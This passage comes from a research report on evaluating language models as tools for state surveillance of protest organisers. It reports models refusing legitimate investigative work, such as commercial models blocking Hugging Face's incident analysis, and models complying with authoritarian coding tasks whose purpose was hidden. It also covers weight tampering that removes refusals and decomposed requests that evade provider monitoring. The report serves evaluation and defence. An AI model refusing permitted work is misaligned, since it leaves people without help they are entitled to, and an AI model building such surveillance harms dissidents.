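GPT-4 processed each Twitter profile in about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour for a person, at a cost of 59 cents. At that price, profiling a million people would cost about $590,000.

### Why a political view is harder to score than a city

None of the eight attributes in the table is a political opinion. A tester can look up which city a person was in on a given date and measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one. Nobody keeps a reliable register of private opinions. People may also support a protest's demands but oppose the march, change their minds within a month, or praise the government because they are afraid of it.

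Researchers therefore use substitutes for a person's real opinion. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats. Debate.org users had stated their own party. The researchers labelled Reddit users by which of two partisan forums they wrote in, provided that other members on average approved of their comments. Five people who checked a sample agreed with these Reddit labels 85% of the time on average.

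GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit when using conversations on non-political topics, where random guessing would score 0.50. Conversations about religion were more revealing than those about sport or fashion, and terms such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" appeared in texts where the model was confident. On Reddit, the F1 rose from 0.61 when the model saw a user's comments from only one forum to 0.80 when it combined its most confident answers across forums.

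Everyone in this test supported one of two parties, and people who write in partisan forums probably reveal their politics more than most. The test therefore can't measure how often a model would wrongly assign a political opinion to someone who has none, and its results may not apply in a country where open opposition is dangerous.

*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou et al., 2026) also found that a writer's history helps. Seven models classified 200 posts from an American political forum as left or right. They were correct 34–42.5% of the time from the post alone and 53.5–74% of the time with a summary of the writer's other posts. Random guessing would be correct about half the time, so something other than difficulty may have lowered the scores for the post alone, which would exaggerate the improvement. The summary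 also contained a guess at the writer's politics, which the models could have copied.

A tester can avoid part of this problem by scoring actions rather than opinions. Whether someone "helped to plan the march on 4 May" has a definite answer if the tester invented the march, while whether they "oppose the government" depends on who is labelling. Actions are also closer to what the police in the invented case want to know.

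### Who knows whom

A system that maps associates has to find the links between people and identify the relationship behind each link. A test should measure precision and recall for the links, then score separately whether the system can tell a fellow organiser from a sister, a landlord or a journalist. A journalist who interviews every organiser may have more links to them than any organiser does, so a system that counts links could rank the journalist as the leader.

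Even a group as small as the forty-member students' union contains 780 pairs of people who could be linked. Suppose 60 pairs are close associates, and a system finds 54 of them but also wrongly links 5% of the other 720 pairs. It then reports 90 links, of which 36 are false, so its precision is 60%. If police investigate everyone linked to a suspect, one false link to a person with 50 contacts brings 50 more people into the investigation. If each of them also has 50 contacts, that could add as many as 2,500 more.

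Governments could analyse contacts on a large scale before language models existed. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites SKYNET, an NSA programme that used communications metadata from 55 million people to estimate who was linked to terrorism. Sucu and colleagues mention a 2008 study that classified forum users' politics with 68% accuracy by combining a simple word-based classifier with records of who quoted whom. Only two of the seven language models they tested were more accurate, although the tests may not be directly comparable. A language model should add most where the content of a conversation shows what a link between people means. A tester could check this by comparing a system given only the contact records with one given both the records and the messages.

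### Joining records that already exist

Some of the most useful records for identifying and tracking dissidents have nothing to do with politics. Sania and colleagues identified the use of centralised administrative data for policing and political punishment as one of the features that enabled authoritarian practices. Fragmented systems carried a different risk, because they spread responsibility among so many organisations that none was clearly accountable.

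Governments can also buy data. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler describes American agencies' use of surveillance contractors as "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, Patel (2026) warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful tool that it could use to surveil Americans. Neither source measures how accurately a model can combine purchased data with government records.

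A phone's location history may come without a name, but it shows where the phone spends the night. A browsing history may reveal an interest in a protest without giving an address. The standard statistical way to match such records multiplies the evidence from each clue:

Odds of a match = prior odds × (m₁ / u₁) × (m₂ / u₂) × …

Here m is the probability that a clue agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u is the probability that it agrees when they don't. Suppose an agency wants to find the owner of a shop account among a million phones.

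| Clue | m | u | Probability of a match so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same home block | 0.9 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Same workplace | 0.8 | 1 in 1,000 | 78% |
| Same gym | 0.7 | 1 in 50 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. That assumption fails when a partner shares the target's home and gym, so wrong matches will often be people close to the target. Tests should include couples, flatmates and relatives who share a phone.

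This kind of matching doesn't need a language model if the records are in tables. A model helps most when a clue is in ordinary text, such as a comment about closing the pharmacy late again, or when one name has several spellings. The tester should therefore run the same records through conventional matching software with and without a model, then repeat both runs after adding the purchased data. The gain from the model may be largest in the second pair of runs, because each clue in the text could match more records.

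Testers often score every pair of records, but this gives large profiles too much weight. If a system wrongly merges two people with 20 records each, it creates 400 false pairs from a single mistake. Testers should also report the share of profiles that contain somebody else's data. In an experiment with AutoProfiler, researchers replaced 10% of each invented user's comments with other people's, and the accuracy of the inferred attributes fell only slightly. But they scored only eight attributes, so the result doesn't show how often a stranger's illness or opinions ended up in the profile.

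### Keeping a profile current

A profile becomes less accurate as people move, change jobs and stop seeing each other. A test should measure how long a system takes to record a real change and what share of the facts in a profile are still true. Testers should also correct a false entry and check whether the system restores it when it rereads the original post.

AutoProfiler reads posts in batches of ten and revises its profile after each batch, which is roughly how a tracking system would work. Its published scores cover only the finished profile, so they don't show how quickly it detects a change. Similarly, the account-linking experiments measured whether a system found the match, but not how soon it did so after a new account appeared.

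### What the banned accounts show

There is direct evidence that some users want help with this work. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* recounts that OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts it attributed to China. Their operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations and was meant to pass its findings to the Chinese authorities. They also used it to translate protest announcements, analyse screenshots of announcements about Uyghur rights protests and write sales material for the tool.

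Most of this was programming and marketing help, and only the translations and screenshots come close to surveillance analysis. The sales material describes what the seller wanted buyers to believe, and the account doesn't establish whether the tool worked, how many people it covered or how often it was wrong. The bans also can't show how common such use is, because they cover only the users OpenAI caught on its own service.

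The paper also cites reports of governments screening social media. Russia's Oculus system reportedly detects banned material and monitors the people who share it, and Iranian agencies have reportedly used automated sentiment analysis to gauge public attitudes. These reports show that states want to screen posts on a large scale, but they don't include error rates.

### An invented city with planted organisers

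A tester could measure how well the whole chain works with a synthetic city of 10,000 residents, in which 50 people are planning a march. Another 500 are bystanders with innocent links to the organisers, such as relatives, flatmates, journalists and spectators. A further 100 are decoys who look like organisers, including a novelist writing about a revolution, the cast of a political play and people an organiser has tried to implicate.

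The tester would first simulate three months of the residents' lives, including where they live, work and shop and whom they meet. The residents' posts, messages, location records, purchases and official files would all be generated from this simulation, so that different sources agree except where the tester has planted errors. Organisers would change their code words every few weeks. The texts should come from some human writers and several models other than those under test. SynthPAI can't serve as the simulated city because its invented people have no location or purchase records.

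The system would have to produce a list of up to 100 suspected organisers, with evidence for each. The table shows invented results.

| Group | People in the city | People on the list | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| Bystanders | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Decoys | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| Other residents | 9,350 | 20 | 0.2% |

The overall false positive rate is about 0.7%, but bystanders are 28 times as likely as other residents to end up on the list. With only 50 organisers, the 70% figure for organisers has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Pooling results from four different cities of this size would reduce it to about six points.

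Halfway through the test, 20 organisers would abandon their accounts and open new ones, and some would also change phones. Several hundred other residents should do the same, because otherwise a new account would mark someone as an organiser. The tester would report the share of organisers found again within a day, a week and a month, and how often the system named the wrong new account. An average time to find them is misleading if it leaves out the people the system never finds. A system that finds five of the 20 within a day and none of the others would average less than a day.

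Some runs should use a city where nobody is planning a march, to measure how many people the system wrongly flags. Others should leave out one source at a time, such as the purchased location data, to measure how much each contributes. As in the test with acted calls, analysts should do the task with and without the model.

The main weakness is that the city reflects its designer's ideas about how organisers behave. If every planted organiser meets people late at night, a system that flags night-time meetings will score well here but wrongly flag many nurses and bar staff in a real city. People who have organised lawful protests could help design the organisers' behaviour, and a second team could build another city without seeing the first. A much lower score on the second city would suggest that the system had relied on the first designer's assumptions.

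## Testing whether small and open-weight models are enough

Most of the strongest results so far come from models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can cut a customer off. A government that could do the same work with an open-weight model on its own machines wouldn't need the company's permission. Whether such a model is good enough depends on the step of the analysis. Small models do well at steps that only require reading a text or looking something up. Stronger models help most when there is little evidence and the user can accept only a few misidentified people.

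### A fair comparison

To find the smallest model that reaches the precision the user requires, a tester would run the same tasks on a frontier model, a large open-weight model and a small one that fits on a single machine. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, and one with 72 billion needs about 144. The tester should also set a minimum recall, because a model that names one person correctly and abstains on everyone else has 100% precision.

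The hard part of comparing models is putting equal effort into each one. Each model should get the same number of hours of work on its instructions, the same tools and the same examples for fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Some developers don't let outsiders fine-tune their best models, so the tester should report one comparison with instructions and tools only, and another with each model in the best set-up a state could realistically get.

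Without that effort, a score of zero can be misleading. In tests by Grainge and colleagues, an open-weight Llama model with 90 billion parameters placed none of the pictures resembling social media posts within 1 km of their true location, but it did so for 14.8% of a set of Flickr photographs. A much smaller Llama model placed 8% of the first set within 1 km, so the large model probably failed to give its answers in a usable form.

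### Reading, attributing and transcribing text

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez et al., 2026) tested how well ten open-weight models could infer personal attributes from 525 synthetic conversations. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and ran on L4 graphics cards, which are modest by data-centre standards. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family, but size is a poor guide when models differ in age and training. Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters beat Qwen3 with 14 billion, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than several smaller models. Gemma 4 also graded the free-text answers, including its own, which may have raised its score.

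The experiment included no frontier model, so it can't show how much accuracy a state would lose by choosing a small one. The results for AutoProfiler, the profiling system described earlier, suggest the loss might be modest. Replacing GPT-4 with the much newer GPT-5 raised the system's accuracy by only two to four percentage points per attribute. An open-weight model as good as GPT-4 at this task would come close to the best measured results on those invented people.

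Most of the best published scores in authorship attribution come from small models. Closed models might score higher, but outside testers can't run the best cross-genre test on them.

Whether small and open-weight models are enough for transcription depends on the language. Open-weight models did well on role-played English calls, but on Levantine Arabic the open-weight Whisper Large v3 made far more errors than OpenAI's closed model. Specialised recognisers beat a general model on Dagbani, so an agency with many recordings of a dialect might do best by training a small model on them. For translation, the tester should give all three models the same dialect messages and compare how many important statements each one preserves.

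One clear advantage of larger models is that they memorize more of their training data. Makhlouf and colleagues prompted four models from one family 5,000 times each with only blank email headers. The models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed mainly in size. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, produced on average one real email address from its training data, and the largest, with 1.4 billion, produced 263. These models are tiny by current standards, but the pattern matters for deanonymization because some models can name well-known people from memory, while a small model has to look more of them up.

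In Wen and Li's interview tests, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 Flash, using web search, named people correctly in 99% of its most confident answers. At least one open-weight model can therefore identify people with very high precision, although that figure excludes everyone it was less sure about.

### Geolocation, where tools can matter more than size

The tests by Grainge and colleagues compare three sizes of one open-weight family with a closed model, all without fine-tuning.

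| Model | Social-media-like pictures placed within 1 km | Right city, average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | 61% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 36% | 29.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 31% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 9% | 27.3% |

The smallest model names the right city about as often as the larger Qwen models, but it rarely finds the street. If the first column is based on only about 100 pictures, the difference between 36% and 31% could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 9% is too large for that.

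Fine-tuning can close much of the gap. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that named the right city for 32.6% of the pictures in the paper's benchmark. After training on about 2,000 worked examples and then 12,000 practice pictures, and with the ability to zoom in and search the web, the model named the right city for 72.7%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-5 and 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its guess was within 3 km of the true location 52.8% of the time, compared with 55.1% for GPT-5 and 64.5% for Gemini.

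The comparison favours GeoVista because it was trained on pictures that resemble the test pictures, and the closed models were not. But a state could train a model on pictures of its own cities in the same way. The benchmark leaves out indoor rooms, so it doesn't measure how well a small model would do with a picture of somebody's kitchen.

In *Thinking with Map*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weight, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model access to online maps. The model could search for shops and other named places, then compare a picture with street maps and satellite images. They also trained it to use these tools and let it make four attempts at each picture, and a second model chose the best one. The table shows the share of pictures located to within 500 metres.

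| Pictures | Gemini 3 Pro with search and maps | Qwen alone | Qwen with maps | Qwen with maps, training and four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese streets, hard cases | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| IMAGEO-2, worldwide | 16.3% | 1.1% | 17.8% | 20.5% |
| GeoBench, the GeoVista benchmark | 37.8% | 12.2% | 49.8% | 57.9% |

Most of the gain came from maps. Across all Chinese pictures, zooming in raised accuracy within 500 metres from 1.1% to 1.5%, web search to 1.8%, and maps to 16.2%.

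Qwen's lead over Gemini is less certain. The Chinese pictures came from AMAP, the mapping service whose database Qwen searched, and each one centres on a named place. That helped Qwen find the answer, though an agency with a detailed map of its capital would have the same advantage. On GeoBench, Gemini 3 Pro placed only 59% of pictures within 750 km, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 97% in the GeoVista test. A newer model is unlikely to be so much worse, so Gemini 3 Pro probably gave no usable answer for many pictures. If it had located those pictures as accurately as the others, it would have placed roughly 60% within 500 metres and matched Qwen.

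GeoVista also did far worse when Ji and colleagues tested it than when its developers did. It placed 26.6% of GeoBench within 2 km, while the developers had reported 52.8% within 3 km. Ji's team asked for coordinates, whereas the developers had let the model give an address and converted it with a mapping service. The answer format can therefore affect results as much as the choice of model.

### Where stronger reasoning helps

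Lermen and colleagues used a cascade, in which cheap methods rule out most candidates and expensive ones check only those that remain. Comparing all 987 LinkedIn profiles with all 89,000 Hacker News accounts would take about 88 million comparisons. Instead, a search narrowed the accounts to 100 candidates per profile and a cheap model picked at most one of them, so the stronger model made at most 987 checks.

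Reasoning effort mattered more when the required precision was higher. At 90% precision, recall was about the same with low effort (55.0%) and high effort (54.2%). At 98% precision, high effort raised recall from 44.8% to 50.0%, and the gap was widest at 99%. On the Reddit film forums, where each user revealed much less, high effort helped even at 90% precision, raising recall from 5.2% to 8.5%. These results are only indirect evidence about model size because they compare one closed model with itself at different effort levels. Every language model in these linking experiments was closed, so a tester should repeat them with an open-weight model in each role.

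In geolocation, a weaker model could do the final check. Ji and colleagues had different models choose among four attempts to locate each of the hard Chinese pictures. With the same 30-billion-parameter model choosing, 14.7% of the pictures were placed within 500 metres of the correct location, compared with 14.9% with GPT-5. The record of each attempt included map results, so the model could check whether the shop in the picture was on the proposed street. Deciding whether two accounts with similar opinions belong to one person is harder, because a map can't confirm the answer.

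On this evidence, small or specialised models are probably good enough to sort posts, infer common attributes, transcribe well-resourced languages and check a location against a map. Models with stronger reasoning are more likely to be worth using to choose between two plausible people, especially at 99% precision, and to work out what to search for.

### What it would cost

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each profile their web-searching agent investigated. A correct identification costs more, because the state also pays for the failed attempts.

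| Group | Profiles | Correct identifications | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | $1.50–$6 |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | $1.90–$7.70 |
| Careers forum users | 36 | 9 | $4–$16 |

Li's attack on the Anthropic interviews was cheaper, at less than $2 for each of its unconfirmed matches.

Running the agent once on 50 million people would cost $50 million to $200 million, which is a lot for most police forces but not for a large intelligence agency. A cascade is much cheaper. If N is the number of people, c₁ the price of screening one person, c₂ the price of the agent and f the share sent on to it:

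Total cost = N × (c₁ + f × c₂)

Suppose a cheap model screens everyone for $0.01 per person and sends 1% of them to the agent. Screening costs $0.5 million and the agent costs $0.5 million to $2 million, so the total is $1.0 million to $2.5 million.

| Method for 50 million people | Screening | Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent for everyone | – | $50–200 million | $50–200 million |
| Screen at $0.01, send on 1% | $0.5 million | $0.5–2 million | $1.0–2.5 million |
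| Screen at $0.10, send on 1% | $5 million | $0.5–2 million | $5.5–7 million |
| Screen at $0.01, send on 10% | $0.5 million | $5–20 million | $5.5–20.5 million |

The one-cent price is an assumption. At $1 per million tokens, a model can read 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words, for one cent. That covers a few months of posts by most people, but not the full history of a heavy user. Screening the whole population would cost about $30 million at the price of AutoProfiler's profiles, which are much more thorough.

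Running a small model locally could cost less than a cent. In the email-address experiment by Makhlouf and colleagues, seven small models produced 315,000 short outputs in 45.5 hours of graphics-card time, or about half a second each. If an hour of that time costs $1, a cent pays for about 70 outputs. Reading a person's posts would take longer than continuing a blank email, so a tester should time the actual task. Model prices change quickly, so the tester should also recalculate the table with prices from the day of the test.

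The cascade also misses some organisers. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an organiser, or 5,000 in the country. If screening catches 80% of them and the agent identifies 67% of those, the state finds about 2,700, at $370 to $930 each. Sending everyone to the agent would find about 3,300, but at $15,000 to $60,000 each, even if the agent could tell for free which people were organisers. A state that could wait would probably choose the cascade and run it again later.

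These totals leave out errors and the staff needed to check for them. The agent named the wrong person for 25 of the 338 Hacker News users. At that rate, 500,000 investigations would produce about 37,000 wrong names, along with the correct names of about 330,000 people who had organised nothing. If each analyst checked 20 names a day and cost $200 a day, checking every name would take about 18,600 working days and cost $3.7 million, more than all the computing. The totals also leave out buying or intercepting the data, storing it, matching accounts to records and building the system. An agency that already holds the data would avoid some of these costs, but a contractor might pay more for the data than for the models.

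Finally, the calculation assumes that the rest of the population is as easy to identify as Hacker News users who publish their LinkedIn profiles. If the agent could identify only one person in twenty, each correct identification would cost $20 to $80, which would still be cheap compared with hours of an investigator's time.

### Working without a provider

A developer can't monitor a model that a ministry runs on its own hardware. Refusals also offer little protection, because whoever holds the weights can train the model not to refuse. Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) report in *SocialHarmBench* that tampering with the weights of open models produced harmful answers almost every time.

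Monitoring may also miss a careful user of a closed model. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers could block their method, because it consists of summaries, searches and rankings that each look harmless. Still, a secretive agency has reason to avoid closed models, because the provider might recognise it even if it hides its identity. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise users who send their prompts through an anonymising service. Matching by embeddings re-identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of users in one dataset and about 10% in another. The method also accepted 10% of false matches, so a match is too unreliable for firm attribution but might prompt a closer look.

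Open weights may help people who want to protect their posts, because they can test a defence directly against the model. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) reports that its full method cut open models' accuracy at inferring personal attributes from real Reddit text to below 5%. Only part of the method works on closed models. An agency can also switch to another model or retrain its current one, so a defence that works against today's open models may not last.

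There is less public evidence that states use open-weight models for surveillance analysis than that they could. The Israeli army's reported use of smaller models on intercepted calls suggests that an agency can do some of this work without a frontier model, but it doesn't show that the army used open-weight models. The NSA's deputy director asked for access to all the models, so the agency seems to want the strongest ones too.

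Testers who rely only on results from frontier models can therefore miss an important capability. A tester who tried only GPT-5 and an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would have concluded that small models were far behind at geolocation, and would have missed how much 2,000 examples and some practice could improve them. An open-weight model can become more capable after its release, so testers should fine-tune it and repeat the test when better tools appear.

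Closed models can also help train open ones. A closed model from ByteDance wrote GeoVista's 2,000 worked examples. A developer that stops its closed model from helping with surveillance might therefore slow the training of small surveillance models, at least until open-weight models can write equally good examples.

### What a frontier model might still add

A defender of frontier-only testing could accept all of this and still object that the narrow tasks leave out the most valuable skill. An investigator has to notice that a case doesn't fit, think of a record nobody mentioned and drop a theory that isn't working. The published results partly support this objection. In the interview tests, finding the right web page limited the agents more than recognising the person on it, and more reasoning improved the searches. A small model may be able to check a match but fail to produce the search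 needed to find it.

The tester could use the invented city with planted organisers to compare small and frontier models. They would first put a small model in every role, then give one role at a time to a frontier model, starting with the planner that decides what to look for. Suppose the small model finds 40% of the organisers at 90% precision. If a frontier planner raises the share found to 70% at the same precision, access to frontier models is an important limit on what the state can do. If the share rises only to 42%, the state hardly needs a frontier model.

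The tester should run this comparison once with the same number of attempts for each model and once with the same budget, because a model that costs a fiftieth as much can make fifty times as many attempts. The extra attempts will help only if there is a way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. The test should also include cases that need a new line of enquiry halfway through, such as when an organiser changes phones and starts using a relative's account. If small models fail on those cases even with the extra attempts, the frontier model adds something that a bigger budget for small models can't replace.

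## Measuring refusal when some requests are legitimate

If a state needs a frontier model to plan its searches, the company that runs the model can try to make it refuse. Refusals are less of an obstacle to a ministry with its own open-weight model than to a stalker, a police officer or a small security unit that uses whatever chatbot is available.

Refusals get in the way of a capability test, which measures what the model can do. A refusal test measures what the model does for an ordinary customer, so the tester leaves the model's safeguards in place. Testers can check a model's guess at a photograph's location against the correct address, but they have to judge whether a request deserved an answer, and reasonable people will disagree about some requests. A tester could ask lawyers, journalists and people who have been targets of surveillance to label each request independently. The tester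 could then report the contested requests separately.

### Why one refusal rate misleads

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. It would also refuse the journalist checking a war video and the family looking for a missing son. The tester therefore needs two rates, and the difference between them shows how well the model tells the requests apart:

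Separation = refusal rate for illegitimate requests − refusal rate for legitimate requests

| Model | Refuses illegitimate requests | Refuses legitimate requests | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| B | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

Model A refuses more illegitimate requests than model B, so it looks safer if the tester reports only the first column. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are illegitimate. Model A refuses nine of them, along with 594 of the 990 legitimate requests. Model B refuses seven illegitimate requests and 99 legitimate ones. Model A therefore refuses 495 more legitimate requests than model B while catching only two more illegitimate ones.

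Separation, the refusal rate on illegitimate requests minus the rate on legitimate ones, can also mislead if the tester reports it alone. A model that refuses 100% of illegitimate requests and 40% of legitimate ones has the same separation as a model that refuses 60% and 0%, but a provider worried about stalkers might prefer the first and a newsroom the second.

### Pairs that differ only in purpose or authority

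The cleanest way to measure how well a model separates legitimate requests from illegitimate ones is to write each request twice, with the same task, data, length and tone, and change only who is asking or why.

| Task | Legitimate version | Illegitimate version |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a war video | A journalist checking its caption | A militia looking for the person who filmed it |
| Trace a phone's movements | Police with a warrant in a kidnapping case | An officer following a former partner |
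| Find where someone now lives | A charity searching for a missing person | A stalker |
| Name the owner of a pseudonymous account | Detectives with a court order about death threats | A unit listing the president's critics |

If only the illegitimate version of each paired request contains words such as "stalk" or "dissident", a model can score well by reacting to those words. Some pairs should keep the purpose the same and change only the requester's authority, such as a detective with and without a warrant. Adding a version that states no purpose would show what the model does by default, which matters because many real users give no reason.

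Pairs also let the tester see where the score comes from. Suppose model B answers 200 pairs:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Refuses only the illegitimate version | 130 |
| Refuses both | 10 |
| Refuses neither | 50 |
| Refuses only the legitimate version | 10 |

The model's separation is (130 − 10) / 200, or 60 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points. The 50 pairs in which it refused neither version show where its safeguards are missing. The ten reversed pairs may be noise, since a model can answer the same request differently on different days. The tester should therefore run every request several times.

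### Claims a model can't check

A stalker can claim to be a worried brother. The model usually has no evidence beyond the user's statement, and a convincing court letter is easy to forge.

Let h be the share of illegitimate users who reveal their purpose, and suppose the rest copy the legitimate version exactly. The model then treats the liars as it treats legitimate users, and the separation in practice is:

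Separation in practice = h × separation on the test

If one in five illegitimate users is candid about their purpose, model B's score falls from 60 points to 12. If none are, it falls to zero, however good the model's judgement. A paired test therefore measures whether a model responds sensibly to what users tell it, which is only part of the protection against misuse.

The rest of the evidence that a request is legitimate has to come from outside the conversation. A provider could verify that an account belongs to a newspaper or a police force and pass that fact to the model in a form the user can't alter. The tester can then repeat the paired requests from verified accounts. A verified officer may still be tracking a former partner, so the tests should include some illegitimate requests from verified users.

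### Requests that state a harmful purpose

Most published tests measure only whether models refuse requests that nobody should make. SocialHarmBench, by Pandey and colleagues, has 585 prompts on seven kinds of political harm, and 98 of them (16.8%) concern surveillance. One of its two automatic classifiers checks whether a response carries out the harmful request. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6% of the surveillance prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash with 10% and GPT-4o with 16%. Five small open-weight models complied with between 22% and 36%.

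These models are now well out of date, and a fifth of the prompts ask for an opinion instead of practical help. Pandey and colleagues also left out any request that could plausibly be innocent. This simplifies scoring, but it removes the cases in which a model has to weigh a request's purpose, so the benchmark can't measure over-refusal or separation.

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, including mass surveillance, disinformation and attempts to target a company's critics. Other models scored each response from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

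Hall also tested requests that hid their purpose. In the hardest scenarios, the request was an ordinary programming job, but the surrounding code plainly belonged to an authoritarian project. All five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose. Opus 4.6 refused to improve code for identifying and disrupting dissidents, but such refusals were very rare.

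Fixing a bug helps a repressive agency less than designing the system would, so these failures are not all equally serious. But they show that a model's refusal of a blunt request is poor evidence of what it will do as a programming assistant, where it may never be told the purpose.

### Later results

Newer models seem to do better. The blog post *The Alignment Tax*, from Live in the Future, reports 20 models' scores on a later version of Hall's test, which used 103 scenarios that Hall had withheld from publication. The scores were taken from the public leaderboard in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 each resisted 91.3% of the scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4%, while DeepSeek V3.2 resisted 1% and Llama 4 Maverick none. When harm emerged gradually over a series of coding requests, Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 cases.

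If these figures are right, the finding that every model misses a purpose hidden in code no longer holds for the best models. But the post is inconsistent, because it reports that Llama 4 Maverick refused every direct request and also lists its total as 0%. The post's breakdown by difficulty needs checking against the original results.

Training may also explain some of the improvement. Hall wrote in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic was using the test to train and evaluate its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 states only that Hall's work inspired one measure in the company's own evaluation. In either case, developers could have trained on the original scenarios and responses, because Hall had published them. He now wants testers to keep new scenarios secret.

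The system card is one of the few sources that give both rates. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless response to 97.98% of harmful requests and refused 0.36% of benign ones. The difference of almost 98 points isn't the separation score described above, because a harmless response need not be a refusal and the two sets aren't matched pairs and cover more than surveillance. Anthropic also dropped a harder set of tests because recent models scored at or near the maximum on both the harmful and benign versions, which suggests the requests were too easy to tell apart.

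Its longer conversations are more informative about surveillance. In one, a simulated user asked for software to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity, first for threat assessment and then for market analysis. The model pointed out that the new label didn't change what the software did, and offered to help group audiences by interests they had chosen to state. In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that it updated its tracking and surveillance conversations and that the model tended to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier. For Opus 5, Anthropic reports one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, so outside testers should repeat them with matched pairs.

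### Requests that sound like ordinary technical work

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent included requests that an engineer might make at work, such as a design for facial recognition across many cameras. They sent 110 requests through ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026, without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 direct requests in plain language (60%). It complied with more of the other 55, which used adversarial phrasing, but these described different scenarios from the direct requests, so the comparison can't show how much the phrasing mattered.

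ChatGPT helped with six of the seven direct requests about surveillance infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only two of the seven about automated monitoring with little human review. It also helped with four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship. The infrastructure requests and the disinformation and censorship requests fall outside this report's definition of surveillance analysis. Including those two groups barely changes the overall rate, since ChatGPT helped with 23 of the remaining 37 requests, or 62%.

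The 60% figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT treats surveillance requests in general. Hussain and Vincent revised their requests after seeing how it responded to early ones, and state that the set isn't a representative sample. Even a random sample of 55 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. They sent each direct request once, and repeated it with an adversarial addition only if it failed. OpenAI's website didn't disclose which model version was answering, so nobody can rerun the test on the same one.

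It is also unclear how many of the 33 requests ChatGPT should have refused. A city's transport department might have a legitimate reason to ask how to link number-plate cameras, for example. The set has no legitimate versions of the requests for comparison. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums, but argue that a chatbot adds risk by combining this information and adapting it to the user's situation. This is plausible, especially for a user with little technical skill, but they didn't compare ChatGPT with a web search, so the study doesn't measure uplift.

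### When investigators are refused

*The Alignment Tax* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and concludes that safety training makes models less useful. The test doesn't support that conclusion because it contains no legitimate requests. A model with perfect judgement would refuse every request in the test and still help journalists with legitimate ones.

Better evidence of over-refusal comes from cybersecurity. After AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. According to Live in the Future, the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then processed more than 17,000 of the attackers' recorded actions with GLM 5.2, a model it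 could run on its own servers.

This was a security investigation, but people who investigate abuses have the same problem. A human rights group that wants to identify the soldiers in a video of a killing has to submit the video, and its request looks like one a militia would make. A low average over-refusal rate on everyday sensitive questions is little evidence that a model will help such a group. Testers should ask working investigators to write the legitimate requests. They should also test the whole service, because filters outside the model may block a request that the model would have answered.

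In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how models respond to people who want help breaking a rule that doesn't deserve obedience, such as a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. The researchers built 1,290 cases, including some in which the rule was just, and screened out those where the injustice was debatable. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests to evade unjust or otherwise indefensible rules. They engaged with the reason the rule was indefensible in 57.5% of cases, but often still declined to help.

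The cases are synthetic and concern rule-breaking in general, so the 75.4% isn't an estimate for surveillance. But it suggests that a model can identify why a request is legitimate and still refuse it. Pattison and colleagues also cite Cui and colleagues, who found that across 32 models, those that were safer on harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones (a correlation of 0.89). A developer that trains only for a higher refusal rate may therefore get a model closer to model A than to model B.

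### How far to trust the grader

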